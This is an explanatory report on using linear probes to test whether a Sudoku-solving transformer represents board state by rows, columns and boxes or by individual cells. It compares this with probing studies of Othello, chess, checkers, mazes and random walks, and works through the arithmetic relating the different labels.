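# Testing with linear probes whether a transformer represents a task's constraints or its surface parts

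## The question, and the Sudoku model used to study it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict one property from a neural network's internal activations, while the network stays fixed. Probes are a standard tool in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers often use them to test whether the activations contain some fact. Work on puzzles and board games has raised a narrower question: if a network tracks a task's current state, how large are the parts it tracks?

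Suppose a Sudoku puzzle's clues include a 9 in row 3, column 5 (R3C5). After a network processes the clues, its activations might carry the fact that R3C5 holds 9. They might instead carry the fact that row 3 already has a 9, and likewise for column 5 and the top middle box. The first description treats the puzzle cell by cell, as it appears on paper, while the second uses the rows, columns and boxes that the rules apply to. A network could also carry both, or carry neither in a form that a simple classifier can pick up.

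Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) studied this question in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, using a small transformer they trained to solve Sudoku. Their method builds on work on the board game Othello, in which researchers found the state of each square in a network trained only on lists of moves.

"World model" has two meanings in machine learning. Here it means an internal representation of the task. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) use the term only for representations that comprehensively reflect the structure of the task domain. An earlier paper, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, has a more specific requirement, that the representation break the task into reusable pieces and the relations that matter between them. This is closer to the Sudoku question,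 but it doesn't specify how large the pieces should be. In reinforcement learning, a world model is a network built solely to simulate an environment, like the Atari simulators that Zhang (2026) examined with probes in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*.

### The rules of Sudoku

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells in nine rows and nine columns, and is divided into nine three-by-three boxes. Some cells are already filled, and these are the clues. The solver fills the rest with digits from 1 to 9 so that every row, column and box contains each digit exactly once. A valid puzzle has only one solution.

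A *constraint unit*, which Kniazev and Fijalkow call a "substructure", is a group of parts to which one rule applies. Sudoku has 27 of them: nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Each cell belongs to three constraint units, one of each type. Describing a board by its cells and describing it by its constraint units are two different *levels of description*.

This report refers repeatedly to three kinds of fact about a board. The *cell digit* is the digit, if any, in a given cell. *Unit presence* is whether a given digit already appears in a given constraint unit. A *candidate* is a digit that can legally go in an empty cell because it does not yet appear in the cell's row, column or box.

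The simplest solving techniques use candidates. For example, an empty cell at row 2, column 6 has 1 and 6 in its row, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in its column, and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in its box. Only 8 remains, so 8 must go there. Solvers call a cell with exactly one candidate a *naked single*.

A *hidden single* is a digit with only one possible place left in some row, column or box. Suppose row 3 still needs a 1, and the cell in column 7 is the only empty cell in that row with 1 as a candidate. The 1 must go there, even though 3, 6 and 8 are also candidates for that cell. A solver has to compare cells across a whole constraint unit to find a hidden single, but can find a naked single from the candidates of one cell.

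These two techniques alone solve many puzzles. On others, the solver runs out of forced moves and has to guess. It picks a cell, tries one candidate, and continues until it solves the puzzle or reaches a contradiction. If it reaches a contradiction, it backtracks, which means it undoes the guess and every move after it, then tries another candidate.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of *tokens* from a fixed vocabulary and, at each position, outputs a probability for every possible next token. In a language model, the tokens are mostly words and pieces of words. In the Sudoku model, nearly every token is one of the 81 × 9 = 729 complete placements, such as "9 in R3C5".

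The network first converts each token into a vector of 576 numbers. This vector is the initial value of the *residual stream*, the vector that the transformer carries at each token position. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The Sudoku model has eight layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block.

Attention moves information between positions. An *attention head* assigns weights only to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions, transforms the result, and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. Each layer of the Sudoku model has eight heads.

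The MLP then works on each position separately. It has 3,456 *neurons* per layer in this model. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. The resulting activation sets how strongly the neuron adds its fixed output vector back into the stream. A neuron can therefore act as a detector, with a large activation under one condition and almost none otherwise.

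After the last layer, the *unembedding* turns the residual stream into a score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. It holds one vector per token, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the final, rescaled stream. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1, with the others unchanged, multiplies its probability relative to any other token by about 2.7. A token whose logit is 10 higher than another's is therefore about 22,000 times as probable.

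### What a linear probe computes

Let x be the residual-stream vector at one position after one layer, and let f be a yes-or-no property of the board, such as "row 3 already has a 9". A probe for f consists of a weight vector w, as long as x, and a single number b, the bias. Its prediction is

P(f = 1 | x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The dot product w·x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The function σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

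For example, suppose the probe uses three activations instead of 576, with weights w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and bias b = −1. For a board with activations x = (2, −1, 0.5), the dot product is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. Adding the bias gives 1, so the predicted probability that row 3 has a 9 is σ(1), or about 73%. For another board with x = (0, 1, 1), the total is −1.5 and the probability is about 18%. With the usual threshold of 50%, the prediction is yes for the first board and no for the second.

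To train a probe, the researcher runs the network on many puzzles, records x for each, works out the true value of f from the board, and adjusts w and b until the predictions match these values as well as possible. Each property needs its own probe, which has 577 adjustable numbers at width 576. The trained weight vector w gives the *probe direction*, the direction in activation space along which the probe's answer moves from no to yes.

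The reason to use a classifier as simple as a linear probe is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode many meaningful properties as directions in activation space. If this is right, the presence of a property shifts the activations along its direction, and a linear probe can detect the shift.

A more flexible classifier would fit more properties, but it could also compute an answer that the network never computed. A linear probe is less able to do this, though it still can to some extent. When a probe succeeds, the property is *decodable*, meaning that the activations contain enough information, in a suitable form, to predict it. It takes a different kind of experiment to establish that the property is also *used*, so that the network's output depends on it as encoded in the activations.

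### Two earlier Sudoku transformers

Kniazev and Fijalkow took most of their design from two earlier projects. Neither was designed to compare levels of description, but their training choices shaped the model that was later probed.

In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024), Shah, Dikkala and colleagues trained a transformer with 8 layers, 8 heads per layer, width 576 and 42 million parameters. They started from a public collection of three million Sudoku puzzles, kept the 1.9 million that a solver could finish with seven human strategies and no guessing, and used about 1.8 million of those for training. The network received each filled cell as three tokens, for the row, the column and the digit.

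The order of the cells in the training sequences greatly affected how many puzzles the model solved completely. It solved 7.2% when the solutions were written from top left to bottom right, about 1% when the order was random, and 87.18% when the sequences followed the order in which the solver had filled the cells. Beam search, which keeps several partial solutions during generation, raised the last figure to 94.21%. When given the cell the solver filled next, the model trained on solver order chose the right digit 99.02% of the time, so most of its difficulty lay in finding a cell that was ready to be filled.

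Shah and colleagues' error analysis is somewhat relevant to constraint units. The model missed cells that were easy because of a box more often than cells that were easy because of a row or column. Shah and colleagues suggest that the input format may be responsible, since it gives each cell's row and column but not its box. They did not test this by adding a box number.

They also looked for candidates without training a probe. For each empty cell, they gave the model the cell's position, forcing it to predict a digit there, and took the k digits with the highest logits, where k was the number of candidates in the solver's own list. The two lists overlapped by 93.19% on average with 35 cells filled, and by 99.37% with 75 filled. These figures somewhat overstate the model's ability, because the test supplies the length of the list and covers only puzzles that the model went on to solve. Near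 the end of a puzzle, many cells have a single candidate left, so agreement largely amounts to naming the right digit. Still, the model ranked legal digits highly even in cells it was not about to fill, although it had never received a candidate list in training.

In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) kept the same architecture but changed the training data. They dropped the five more elaborate strategies and kept only naked and hidden singles. When neither could fill another cell, the training sequences showed a guess, its consequences and, if it failed, a return to the guess and a second attempt. They encoded each placement as one token instead of three. The puzzles came from a random generator, so the model saw each one only once.

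Giannoulis and colleagues also changed the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A Sudoku position often allows several correct next moves, but ordinary next-token training rewards only the one that comes next in the sequence. Their loss was −Σ log p_i, summed over every valid next token i, where p_i is the probability that the model gives that token. The resulting model solved 98.9% of a sample of 100,000 puzzles from the original three-million-puzzle collection, against 67.16% for the model of Shah and colleagues. Much of that gap comes from puzzles that need a guess, which the older model had never learned to make.

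### Training the model and placing the probes

Kniazev and Fijalkow adopted the single-token placements and the backtracking from this second project, but they returned to the public puzzle collection for data and to the ordinary next-token loss. They kept the architecture at 8 layers, 8 heads per layer and a width of 576.

Because each placement is a single token, "9 in R3C5" and "9 in R3C8" start out as unrelated vocabulary items. Nothing in the input marks them as sharing a row, and no token stands for a row, column or box. The network therefore has to learn any grouping of placements by constraint unit during training.

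A training sequence, or trace, contains the clues, one token each, then the token [clues_end], then the solver's moves. The solver first enters every naked single it can find, then looks for hidden singles. When it finds neither, it chooses at random among the cells with the fewest candidates, and the trace records a [push] followed by the guessed placement. If the guess fails, the trace records a [pop] as the solver backtracks, then another [push] and the next candidate. A final token marks the finished grid.

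The solver picks at random when several moves rank equally, so the network cannot score well by learning one fixed order of cells. This randomness also has part of the same effect as the special loss. If a position has four naked singles, each is about equally likely to come next in a trace, so the ordinary loss favours spreading probability over all four.

The model trained for six epochs on 2.7 million puzzles, with one trace per puzzle. Kniazev and Fijalkow cut traces at 250 tokens, which affected only the hardest 0.9%. The loss applied only to tokens after [clues_end], so the network was not trained to predict clues. Its processing of the clues could reduce the loss only by helping it predict later moves.

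On 150,000 test puzzles, the model filled 98.4% of cells correctly and completed 97.5% of grids without an error. If errors fell independently, a model with 98.4% accuracy per cell would complete a puzzle with 55 empty cells only about 41% of the time. The errors must instead cluster in a few grids, where on average roughly two thirds of the scored cells are wrong. On the other grids the model is close to a perfect solver, so it must somehow respect the rules.

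The main probes use activations from the [clues_end] token, which appears in every trace after all the clues and before the model's first move. Kniazev and Fijalkow recorded the residual stream there after each of the eight layers, for 6,400 puzzles outside the model's training set. They trained the probes on 5,120 of these puzzles and tested them on the other 1,280.

The paper is listed under ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, but the entry does not specify whether it belongs to the main track or a workshop. Its date, May 2026, would suit a workshop. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's call for papers, in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, set a deadline of 8 May and invited both unpublished work and papers already accepted by the main conference. The paper's track and the kind of review it went through remain unconfirmed.

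Kniazev and Fijalkow claim that the model organises the board state around rows, columns and boxes instead of cell by cell. They cite probes that predict almost perfectly whether a digit appears in a given row, column or box, but predict the digit in a given cell less well. They also claim that a small set of neurons in the last layer detects naked singles. Each of these neurons responds to a naked single in one cell and pushes the model to fill that cell.

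## Choosing what the probe should predict

If a linear probe fails to predict which digit is in R3C5, the network may have discarded that information or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. It may also represent a closely related property that serves the task better, for which nobody trained a probe. A low score doesn't distinguish between these cases, because a probe tests only the labels the researcher chose. In the best-known example, two teams probed the same Othello network and reached opposite conclusions about linear probes because they labelled the discs differently.

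### Two ways to label an Othello board

Othello is a two-player game played on an 8 × 8 board. Players take turns placing a disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of their own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A disc stays on its tile for the rest of the game, but its colour can change many times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer of width 512 on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token named one of 60 tiles (the four centre tiles start out filled), and nothing in the input marked whose disc it was. The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They also trained a version on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible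 opening moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memorised games can't explain the result.

They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty, which is how a person looking at the board would describe it. The linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer and 23.1% at the last one. Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of about 53%, but linear probes on an untrained, randomly initialized network already got down to 26.7%. Training the network lowered that by only about six percentage points, even at the best layer.

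A more flexible probe, a small two-layer neural network, did much better than the linear classifier. Its error fell from 11.3% after the transformer's first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, while the same kind of probe on the untrained transformer stayed above 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the transformer represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network with different labels. They labelled each tile "mine" if it held the current player's disc, "yours" if it held the opponent's, and "empty" otherwise. A disc that isn't flipped therefore changes label every turn. The table gives their probe accuracies, in per cent, at eight successive points in the network.

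| Point in the network | Linear probe, black/white/empty | Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | Linear probe, mine/yours/empty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 6 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 7 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 8 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, a linear probe beat the nonlinear one at every point.

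The three columns may not line up exactly. The black/white/empty figures seem to start at the embedding, before any layer has run, where a probe does about as well as guessing each tile's most likely state for that stage of the game (61.8%). The last column (mine/yours/empty) probably starts one layer later, because its first figure, 90.9%, is too high for the embedding. Nanda and colleagues report that their probe reaches only 76.8% there on the easier task of separating empty tiles from occupied ones. This doesn't affect the conclusion, since the linear black/white/empty probes never get past 75%.

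The two teams also report slightly different accuracies for the same labels. Li and colleagues' linear probes reached at most 79.6%. The teams' baselines, linear probes on an untrained network, differ far more, scoring about 73% for Li and colleagues and at most 37% for Nanda and colleagues. How much of a probe's score is attributed to training therefore depends heavily on the baseline, although 99.6% is far above both.

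### Why the relabelling works

The Othello network predicts moves for both players. To move, Black needs a line of white discs with a black disc at the far end, and White needs the reverse. Both cases follow the same rule if the discs are called "mine" and "yours", since each player needs a line of yours with one of mine at the far end. A network that encodes discs relative to the current player can therefore apply the same weights on every turn. If it encoded black and white, it would have to learn the rule twice or convert the colours first.

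Both sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do the conversion, though, and a little algebra shows why. For an occupied tile, let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let s be +1 when Black is the current player and −1 when White is. The colour of the disc is then c = m × s, where +1 means black. Now suppose the activations encode m along one direction u and s along another direction v:

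x = m·u + s·v

A linear probe can predict m from the part of x along u, but no linear probe can predict c correctly in all four cases. Its score, w·x + b, would have to be positive when the disc is black (x = u + v or x = −u − v) and negative when the disc is white (x = u − v or x = −u + v). The two black scores add up to 2b, and so do the two white scores, so 2b would have to be both positive and negative.

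This is the XOR problem. A probe with a hidden layer can solve it by combining m and s itself, which would explain why Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes succeeded. If so, the probes did part of the computation behind their 98% accuracy.

The algebra shows that the linear probes would fail if the network encoded the board this way, but it doesn't prove that the network does. Nanda and colleagues also found evidence that doesn't depend on their probe scores. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so each head alternates between odd and even positions in the sequence. They could also change the predicted moves by pushing the activations along the new probe directions.

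Only the colours were hard to predict. The tokens name the tiles that players have used, so the network can compute which tiles are occupied by collecting earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues' probe separated empty from occupied tiles with 98.9% accuracy straight after the first attention block. A single score for black/white/empty hides the difference between this easy distinction and the harder one between black and white.

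Another probe predicted whether a tile had just flipped, which a still picture of the board can't show. Because flips are rare, this probe was scored with F1, which balances missed flips against false alarms. F1 rose from 74.8 at the first point to 97.1 at the sixth. The network therefore carries information about the latest change as well as the current position, and success with one set of labels doesn't mean that no other set fits.

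### Chess, checkers and mazes

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer transformer on 16 million human chess games to predict the transcripts one character at a time. The probes classified each square as empty or as one of six kinds of piece in either colour, for a total of 13 classes. They reached 99.1% accuracy on the smaller network and 99.6% on the larger one. Probes on untrained networks scored about 75%, but a probe that always predicted "empty" would score at least 50%, because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty.

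Karvonen adopted the mine/yours idea by training one set of 64 probes for White's moves and another for Black's. But within White's moves, "white" and "mine" refer to the same pieces, so the probes would do just as well on a network that stored absolute colours. The chess result is good evidence that piece positions are linearly decodable, but it doesn't test whether the network labels pieces as "mine" and "yours". The argument for relative labels is also somewhat weaker in chess than in Othello, because white and black pawns move in opposite directions, so the two sides' rules differ slightly.

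Karvonen also labelled games by player skill, which is neither on the board nor in the rules. Stronger players make different moves, so an estimate of skill helps to predict the next character. He first used the white player's Elo rating, the standard numerical measure of chess strength, as the label. The probe was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so even a poor probe couldn't miss by much. He then kept the same property but simplified the label, training a probe only to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. Accuracy was 90.5% on the larger network and 69.3% on its untrained counterpart, a much clearer gap.

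*CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) used probes to classify each of the 32 playable squares as mine, yours or empty. Accuracy was better than with random weights and rose with depth in the eight-layer network, but it stayed below 90%. One possible reason is that the network was weaker or had seen too little data, since it was trained on only 22,607 human games. A checkers piece that reaches the far side becomes a king and may move backwards, but the three labels don't distinguish kings from ordinary pieces, so these probes can't show whether the network tracks kings.

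Joshi and colleagues also trained a network on random games. Very few of the games it produced counted as valid, partly because their test rejects a whole game for one wrong character. Yet they could decode the board about as accurately from its activations as from those of the network that played well, which is a reason to be cautious about probe scores. They call probe accuracy a weak signal, and they ran no interventions.

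In *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy and colleagues labelled each pair of neighbouring cells by whether a passage joins them. Linear probes could reconstruct the whole maze from the residual stream at a single token. Kniazev and Fijalkow list this paper with the Othello and chess work as cases of "one feature per cell", which isn't quite right, since each label describes a pair of cells. They therefore slightly overstate the contrast between Sudoku and all earlier results, although a pair of cells is still much smaller than a row of nine.

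### Labels taken from the prediction itself

The skill label worked because skill affects the next move. More recent work builds on this idea by deriving its labels from the probabilities that the network has to predict. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026) trained small transformers on random walks. A walker starts at the centre of a grid and takes 20 steps, each left, right, up or down. In the simplest version, it must end where it began, and every route that does so is equally likely. The network receives up to eight steps and predicts the next one.

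This task has two natural descriptions. The walker's position and the number of steps taken determine the probabilities of every possible future route. The probabilities of the next step alone contain less information. Let (x, y) be the position relative to the start, τ the number of steps left, u = x + y and v = x − y. Every step changes both u and v by +1 or −1. If Δu and Δv are those changes, then

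P(step) = ¼ · (1 − (u/τ)·Δu) · (1 − (v/τ)·Δv).

A walker that has gone five steps to the right is at (5, 0) with 15 steps left, so u/τ and v/τ are both 1/3. Another walker, at (4, 0) after eight steps with 12 left, has the same ratios. Both walkers step left next with probability 4/9, up or down with probability 2/9 each, and right with probability 1/9. A network that only has to predict the next step could treat them as identical, even though their later routes differ.

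The transformers kept such cases apart. Just after the first attention block, linear probes could decode x/t, y/t and log t, where t is the number of steps taken. Brenner and colleagues also predicted the activations from these three numbers, which accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation. Labels for the next-step probabilities showed the opposite pattern, as they were hard to decode just after attention and almost perfectly decodable at the end of the network.

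That last result is nearly guaranteed. The logits are a linear function of the final activations, and the next-step labels are a linear function of the log-probabilities, so any network that has learned the task will pass. In general, when a label is close to the output, we learn little by decoding it from the last layer and would learn more by decoding it from an early one.

The form of the position labels also matters. The attention head gives roughly equal weight to all the steps so far, so it computes the average displacement, x/t. The position x is this average multiplied by t, and a linear probe can't exactly compute the product of two encoded quantities. The disc colours in Othello pose a similar problem.

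These are toy networks of one or two layers, and the pattern does not carry over to every architecture. Brenner and colleagues trained 60 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and update a single memory vector. The recurrent networks predicted the walks equally well, and probes could decode both kinds of label from their activations. But the three position numbers accounted for only part of the variation in those activations, so the task alone was not enough to predict which description would dominate them.

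### The order in which the Sudoku labels came

Kniazev settled on the constraint-unit labels in the Sudoku study after a series of corrections. The first labels marked whether each cell was filled or empty. Linear probes on the middle layers predicted this almost perfectly, much as with occupied tiles in Othello.

The next label was the digit in each cell. Kniazev and Fijalkow say they chose it because a Sudoku grid visibly consists of cells and because the Othello work had used the smallest part of the board. They trained 81 probes per layer, one for each cell, with a class for each of the nine digits. The probes had no class for an empty cell, so the label only makes sense for cells that hold a clue. Accuracy levelled off at about 80%.

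The 80% applies only to what the probes can decode from the activations at the [clues_end] token, so it doesn't show that the network has lost a fifth of the clues. Although the clues come directly before that token in the input, the network may have little need to copy them there. A later layer or a later token can still attend to the original clue, and the digit is trivially decodable from the embedding at that clue's own token.

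Kniazev and Fijalkow then followed the Othello example and changed the property being predicted, while still probing single cells. The network may have worked mainly with the digits that could still go into a cell, so they trained 729 yes-or-no probes, one for each digit in each cell, to predict whether the digit would be a valid candidate if the cell were empty. These probes were perfect in some of the middle layers. Since a label about a single cell can do this well, the problem with the cell-digit label can't be only that it covers one cell.

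The weight vectors of the candidate probes overlapped for cells in the same row, column or box, which suggested that they shared components. Under the rules, a cell's candidates also depend entirely on which digits its three units (its row, column and box) already contain. Kniazev and Fijalkow therefore finally trained 243 probes for unit presence, one for each digit in each of the 27 units, and these were perfect too.

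Kniazev at first took the mediocre cell-digit scores as a sign that the representation was incomplete. He later thought that a failed probe may reflect the experimenter's categories more than the network's. The paper similarly warns that an imperfect probe "does not rule out encoding at a different level of abstraction".

Changing the labels after a probe fails is sometimes right, but a researcher who may do so after every failure will probably find a label that works, and can easily dismiss each failure along the way. In Othello, there was a reason to expect that a network that plays both sides would use the new labels, and the attention heads gave separate support. In Sudoku, there is a similar reason in the rules. A relabelling without such a reason would deserve much less trust, even if the probe were just as accurate.

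### When two studies mean different things by "candidate"

Even a label with a standard name, such as "candidate", can be defined in more than one way. Shah and colleagues compared their model's top-ranked digits with their solver's candidate lists. Their solver removes digits that already appear in the cell's row, column or box, but it also removes digits by more elaborate deductions. For instance, if two cells in a box can each hold only 1 or 9, no other cell in that box can hold either digit. A digit can therefore be a candidate by Kniazev and Fijalkow's definition but be missing from Shah and colleagues' list.

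The two studies also tested different things. Shah and colleagues use the term "linear probing" in their abstract, but they asked the model about one cell at a time, so it could have worked out the candidates for that cell at that moment. Kniazev and Fijalkow read the candidates for all 81 cells from one vector, before any cell had come up. Only their result bears on whether the network maintains a description of the whole board. Shah and colleagues' older result still suggests that candidates matter for the output, which is a good reason to try them as labels.

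### Writing the labels before training the probes

Listing descriptions of the task before training any probe would have avoided some of the detours in these cases. The descriptions come from three sources: what a person sees, what the rules refer to, and what would help predict the next token. The table lists them for four of the tasks above.

| Source of the label | Othello | Chess | Random walk | Sudoku |
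| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display | Black, white or empty tile | Piece on each square | Position on the grid | Filled or empty cell; cell digit |
| Rules | Mine, yours or empty tile; tiles that just flipped | My pieces and your pieces | Position relative to the endpoint; steps left | Candidate; unit presence |
| Prediction target | Legal next moves | Legal next moves; player skill | Probability of each next step | Naked singles; hidden singles |

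Some labels could fit in more than one row of the list, which is fine because the list is meant to show gaps. For example, Kniazev and Fijalkow's three main families of probes don't include hidden singles. A label for these would be a natural addition, and it would test a fact about a whole constraint unit beyond which digits are already there.

The next step is to write a short program for each label that computes its value from the true state of the board. This means deciding how to handle awkward cases, such as the "digit" of an empty cell or the candidates of a filled one. It also shows whether a label's meaning depends on something else the network tracks. If "black" means "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even turns, it is worth writing both versions, because a linear probe may be able to find only one of them. The same applies to a total and an average, or to a number and a pair of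 well-separated groups.

The next step is to count how often each label takes each value and split labels that mix easy and hard distinctions, since easy cases such as empty squares can raise an average a great deal. The last step is to train probes for every label on every layer, run the same probes on an untrained copy of the network, and report the labels that failed along with those that worked. If a new label comes up only after the results are in, the report should say so, and the label should be tested on boards that weren't used to come up with it.

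## Working out which description implies which

Some of the Sudoku labels follow from others by simple arithmetic. If a network encodes one label in a suitable form, a linear probe for another label can succeed even if the network never computed that label separately. Before comparing scores, we need to work out what scores to expect under each hypothesis. Kniazev and Fijalkow cover this in a short paragraph. The derivation below is this report's own, except for results credited to named papers.

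### From cell digits to unit presence

Let the indicator y(c,d) be 1 if cell c holds digit d, and 0 otherwise. Each of the model's 729 placement tokens has one indicator. Integer programming uses the same variables for Sudoku because they turn every rule into a simple linear equation, as *When Natural Variables Are Not Enough* (2026) explains.

Let u(S,d) be 1 if digit d already stands somewhere in constraint unit S. A legal board never has the same digit twice in a unit, so

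u(S,d) = the sum of y(c,d) over the nine cells c in S.

Suppose the network uses an additive cell code, in which each placement on the board adds its own vector to the activations. Suppose also that each placement has weights w and a bias b for which w·x + b is close to y(c,d). Adding the nine weight vectors and the nine biases for digit 9 in row 3 gives a linear probe for "row 3 already has a 9". If each of the nine readings is off by less than 1/18, their total is off by less than 1/2, so a threshold of 1/2 always gives the right answer.

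### From unit presence to candidates

For an empty cell c, add up the three presence values for its row, column and box:

n(c,d) = u(row,d) + u(column,d) + u(box,d).

The digit d is a candidate exactly when n(c,d) = 0, so a linear probe can use the score 1/2 − n(c,d), which is positive for candidates and negative for all other digits. Whether d is a candidate is therefore a linear threshold function of unit presence, but not a linear function of it. For example, the linear formula 1 − n(c,d) gives −1 instead of 0 when d is in the row and the column but not in the box. This doesn't affect a yes-or-no probe, which needs only the threshold.

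Kniazev and Fijalkow write that a digit *absent* from a cell's row, column or box can't be a candidate for that cell, but the word should be *present*. Their formal definition of a candidate is correct, so this looks like a slip.

The candidate lists also determine unit presence. If row 3 of a solvable puzzle has no 9 yet, the 9 must go into one of that row's empty cells, so 9 is a candidate there. If row 3 already has a 9, none of its empty cells has 9 as a candidate. The two descriptions therefore carry the same information about where digits can still go, so perfect probe scores on both are less impressive than two independent successes would be.

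The derivation holds for empty cells, but for filled cells it holds only if the labels are computed with the formula. If R3C5 holds 9, the formula gives n = 3, so 9 is not a candidate. But "would 9 be legal here if the cell were empty?" could also mean that we first remove the 9, in which case 9 is legal. An empty cell with 9s elsewhere in its row, column and box also has n = 3, but 9 is not legal there. So on this second reading, unit presence no longer determines the label.

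### Two boards with the same unit presence

Unit presence, meaning which digits appear in each row, column and box, doesn't determine cell digits. Suppose one board has a digit d at R1C1 and R2C4, and another has it at R2C1 and R1C4 instead. On both boards, d is in rows 1 and 2, columns 1 and 4, and the top left and top middle boxes, so all 27 presence values for d are the same.

These boards differ in which cells are filled, though, and the cell-digit probes only covered filled cells. A fairer counterexample keeps the same cells filled and swaps two digits:

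| Cell | Board A | Board B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1C1 | 3 | 7 |
| R1C4 | 7 | 3 |
| R2C1 | 7 | 3 |
| R2C4 | 3 | 7 |

Each of the six units involved contains a 3 and a 7 on both boards. Sudoku writers know this pattern from puzzles with more than one solution. In *Linear Equations for Solving Partial Latin Squares and Sudokus*, Pöppel (2025) notes that four unknown cells in two rows, two columns and two blocks can have two valid fillings.

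If the two boards are otherwise identical, every empty cell has the same candidates on both, and any way of completing one also completes the other. The solver that produced the training traces would choose among the same moves from there on. Distinguishing the two boards therefore wouldn't help a network trained to predict those moves. This is a good reason, independent of any probe score, to expect unit presence in the activations.

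But the solver also needs information about which cells are still empty, and the first pair of boards shows that unit presence doesn't determine this. A network organised by units would still need to represent whether each of the 81 cells is filled. Kniazev's probes for filled and empty cells were close to perfect, so his earlier blog post, *A sudoku-solving transformer represents the board by substructure, not by cell*, goes too far in concluding that the model doesn't represent individual cells at all.

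### How far unit presence narrows down a cell digit

Unit presence rules out most of the alternatives to the digit in a filled cell, though it doesn't determine the digit. The true digit is always present in the cell's row, column and box, so it has n = 3. A nine-class linear probe could pick the digit with the highest n and would be wrong only when another digit also has n = 3.

We can estimate how often that happens. On a board with 25 clues placed at random, each of the 80 cells other than a given clue is itself a clue with probability 24/80 = 0.3. In the finished grid, the eight other digits fill the rest of the given clue's box. Four of them are in cells that also share its row or column, and each of these digits reaches n = 3 if two particular cells are clues, which has probability 0.3² = 0.09. The other four digits need three particular cells to be clues, which has probability 0.3³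 = 0.027.

The chance that no other digit ties with the true one is about 0.91⁴ × 0.973⁴ = 0.61. If the probe breaks ties at random, it is correct about 79% of the time. The same calculation gives about 84% for 22 clues and 74% for 28.

The cell-digit probes levelled off at about 80% accuracy. A network that encoded no cell digits, only which digits are present in each unit, would score about the same, so the 80% doesn't show that the network encodes four-fifths of the cell digits. The two figures are this close partly by luck, because real clues aren't placed at random and a trained probe could pick up further hints from other units.

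### Counting dimensions

For each digit there are 27 presence values, but they can't all vary independently. The top three rows cover the same 27 cells as the top three boxes, so

u(row 1) + u(row 2) + u(row 3) = u(box 1) + u(box 2) + u(box 3).

Both sides count how often the digit occurs in that band of the grid. The other two bands give two more such equations, and the three vertical stacks of boxes give another three. These six equations leave 27 − 6 = 21 independent quantities per digit, or 189 for all nine digits. Pöppel also gets 21 by computing the rank of the matrix that records which cells belong to which units.

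Dukes and Nimegeers (2023), in *The linear system for Sudoku and a fractional completion threshold*, analyse a system that also includes the rule of one digit per cell. Their formula gives a rank of 249 for the ordinary 9 × 9 grid. The probe labels for unit presence and for whether each cell is filled therefore contain 249 independent quantities in total.

| Description | Labels | Independent quantities |
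| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit presence | 243 | 189 |
| Unit presence and filled cells | 324 | 249 |
| Cell digits | 729 | 729 |

The Sudoku model's residual stream has 576 dimensions, which is enough to give each of the 249 quantities its own orthogonal direction but too few to do the same for 729 cell-digit indicators. This doesn't show that the network lacks room for cell digits, or that a lack of room is why the probes fail to read them.

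### Why 729 features can fit in 576 dimensions

*Superposition* means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them directions that are only roughly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small networks did this when the features were sparse, meaning few were active at once. Superposition causes interference, because each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of the others. Cell digits are sparse, since a board with 25 clues has only 25 of the 729 indicators at 1.

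Suppose each placement has a random direction of length 1. In 576 dimensions, the dot product of two such directions is typically about 1/√576 = 1/24 in size. A probe that uses the placement's own direction gives 1 if the placement is on the board and 0 if it isn't, plus interference from the other clues. Twenty-five terms of this size with random signs typically add up to about √25/24, or 0.21. With a threshold of 0.5, a little under 1% of the probe outputs are wrong, or about six of the 729 on each board.

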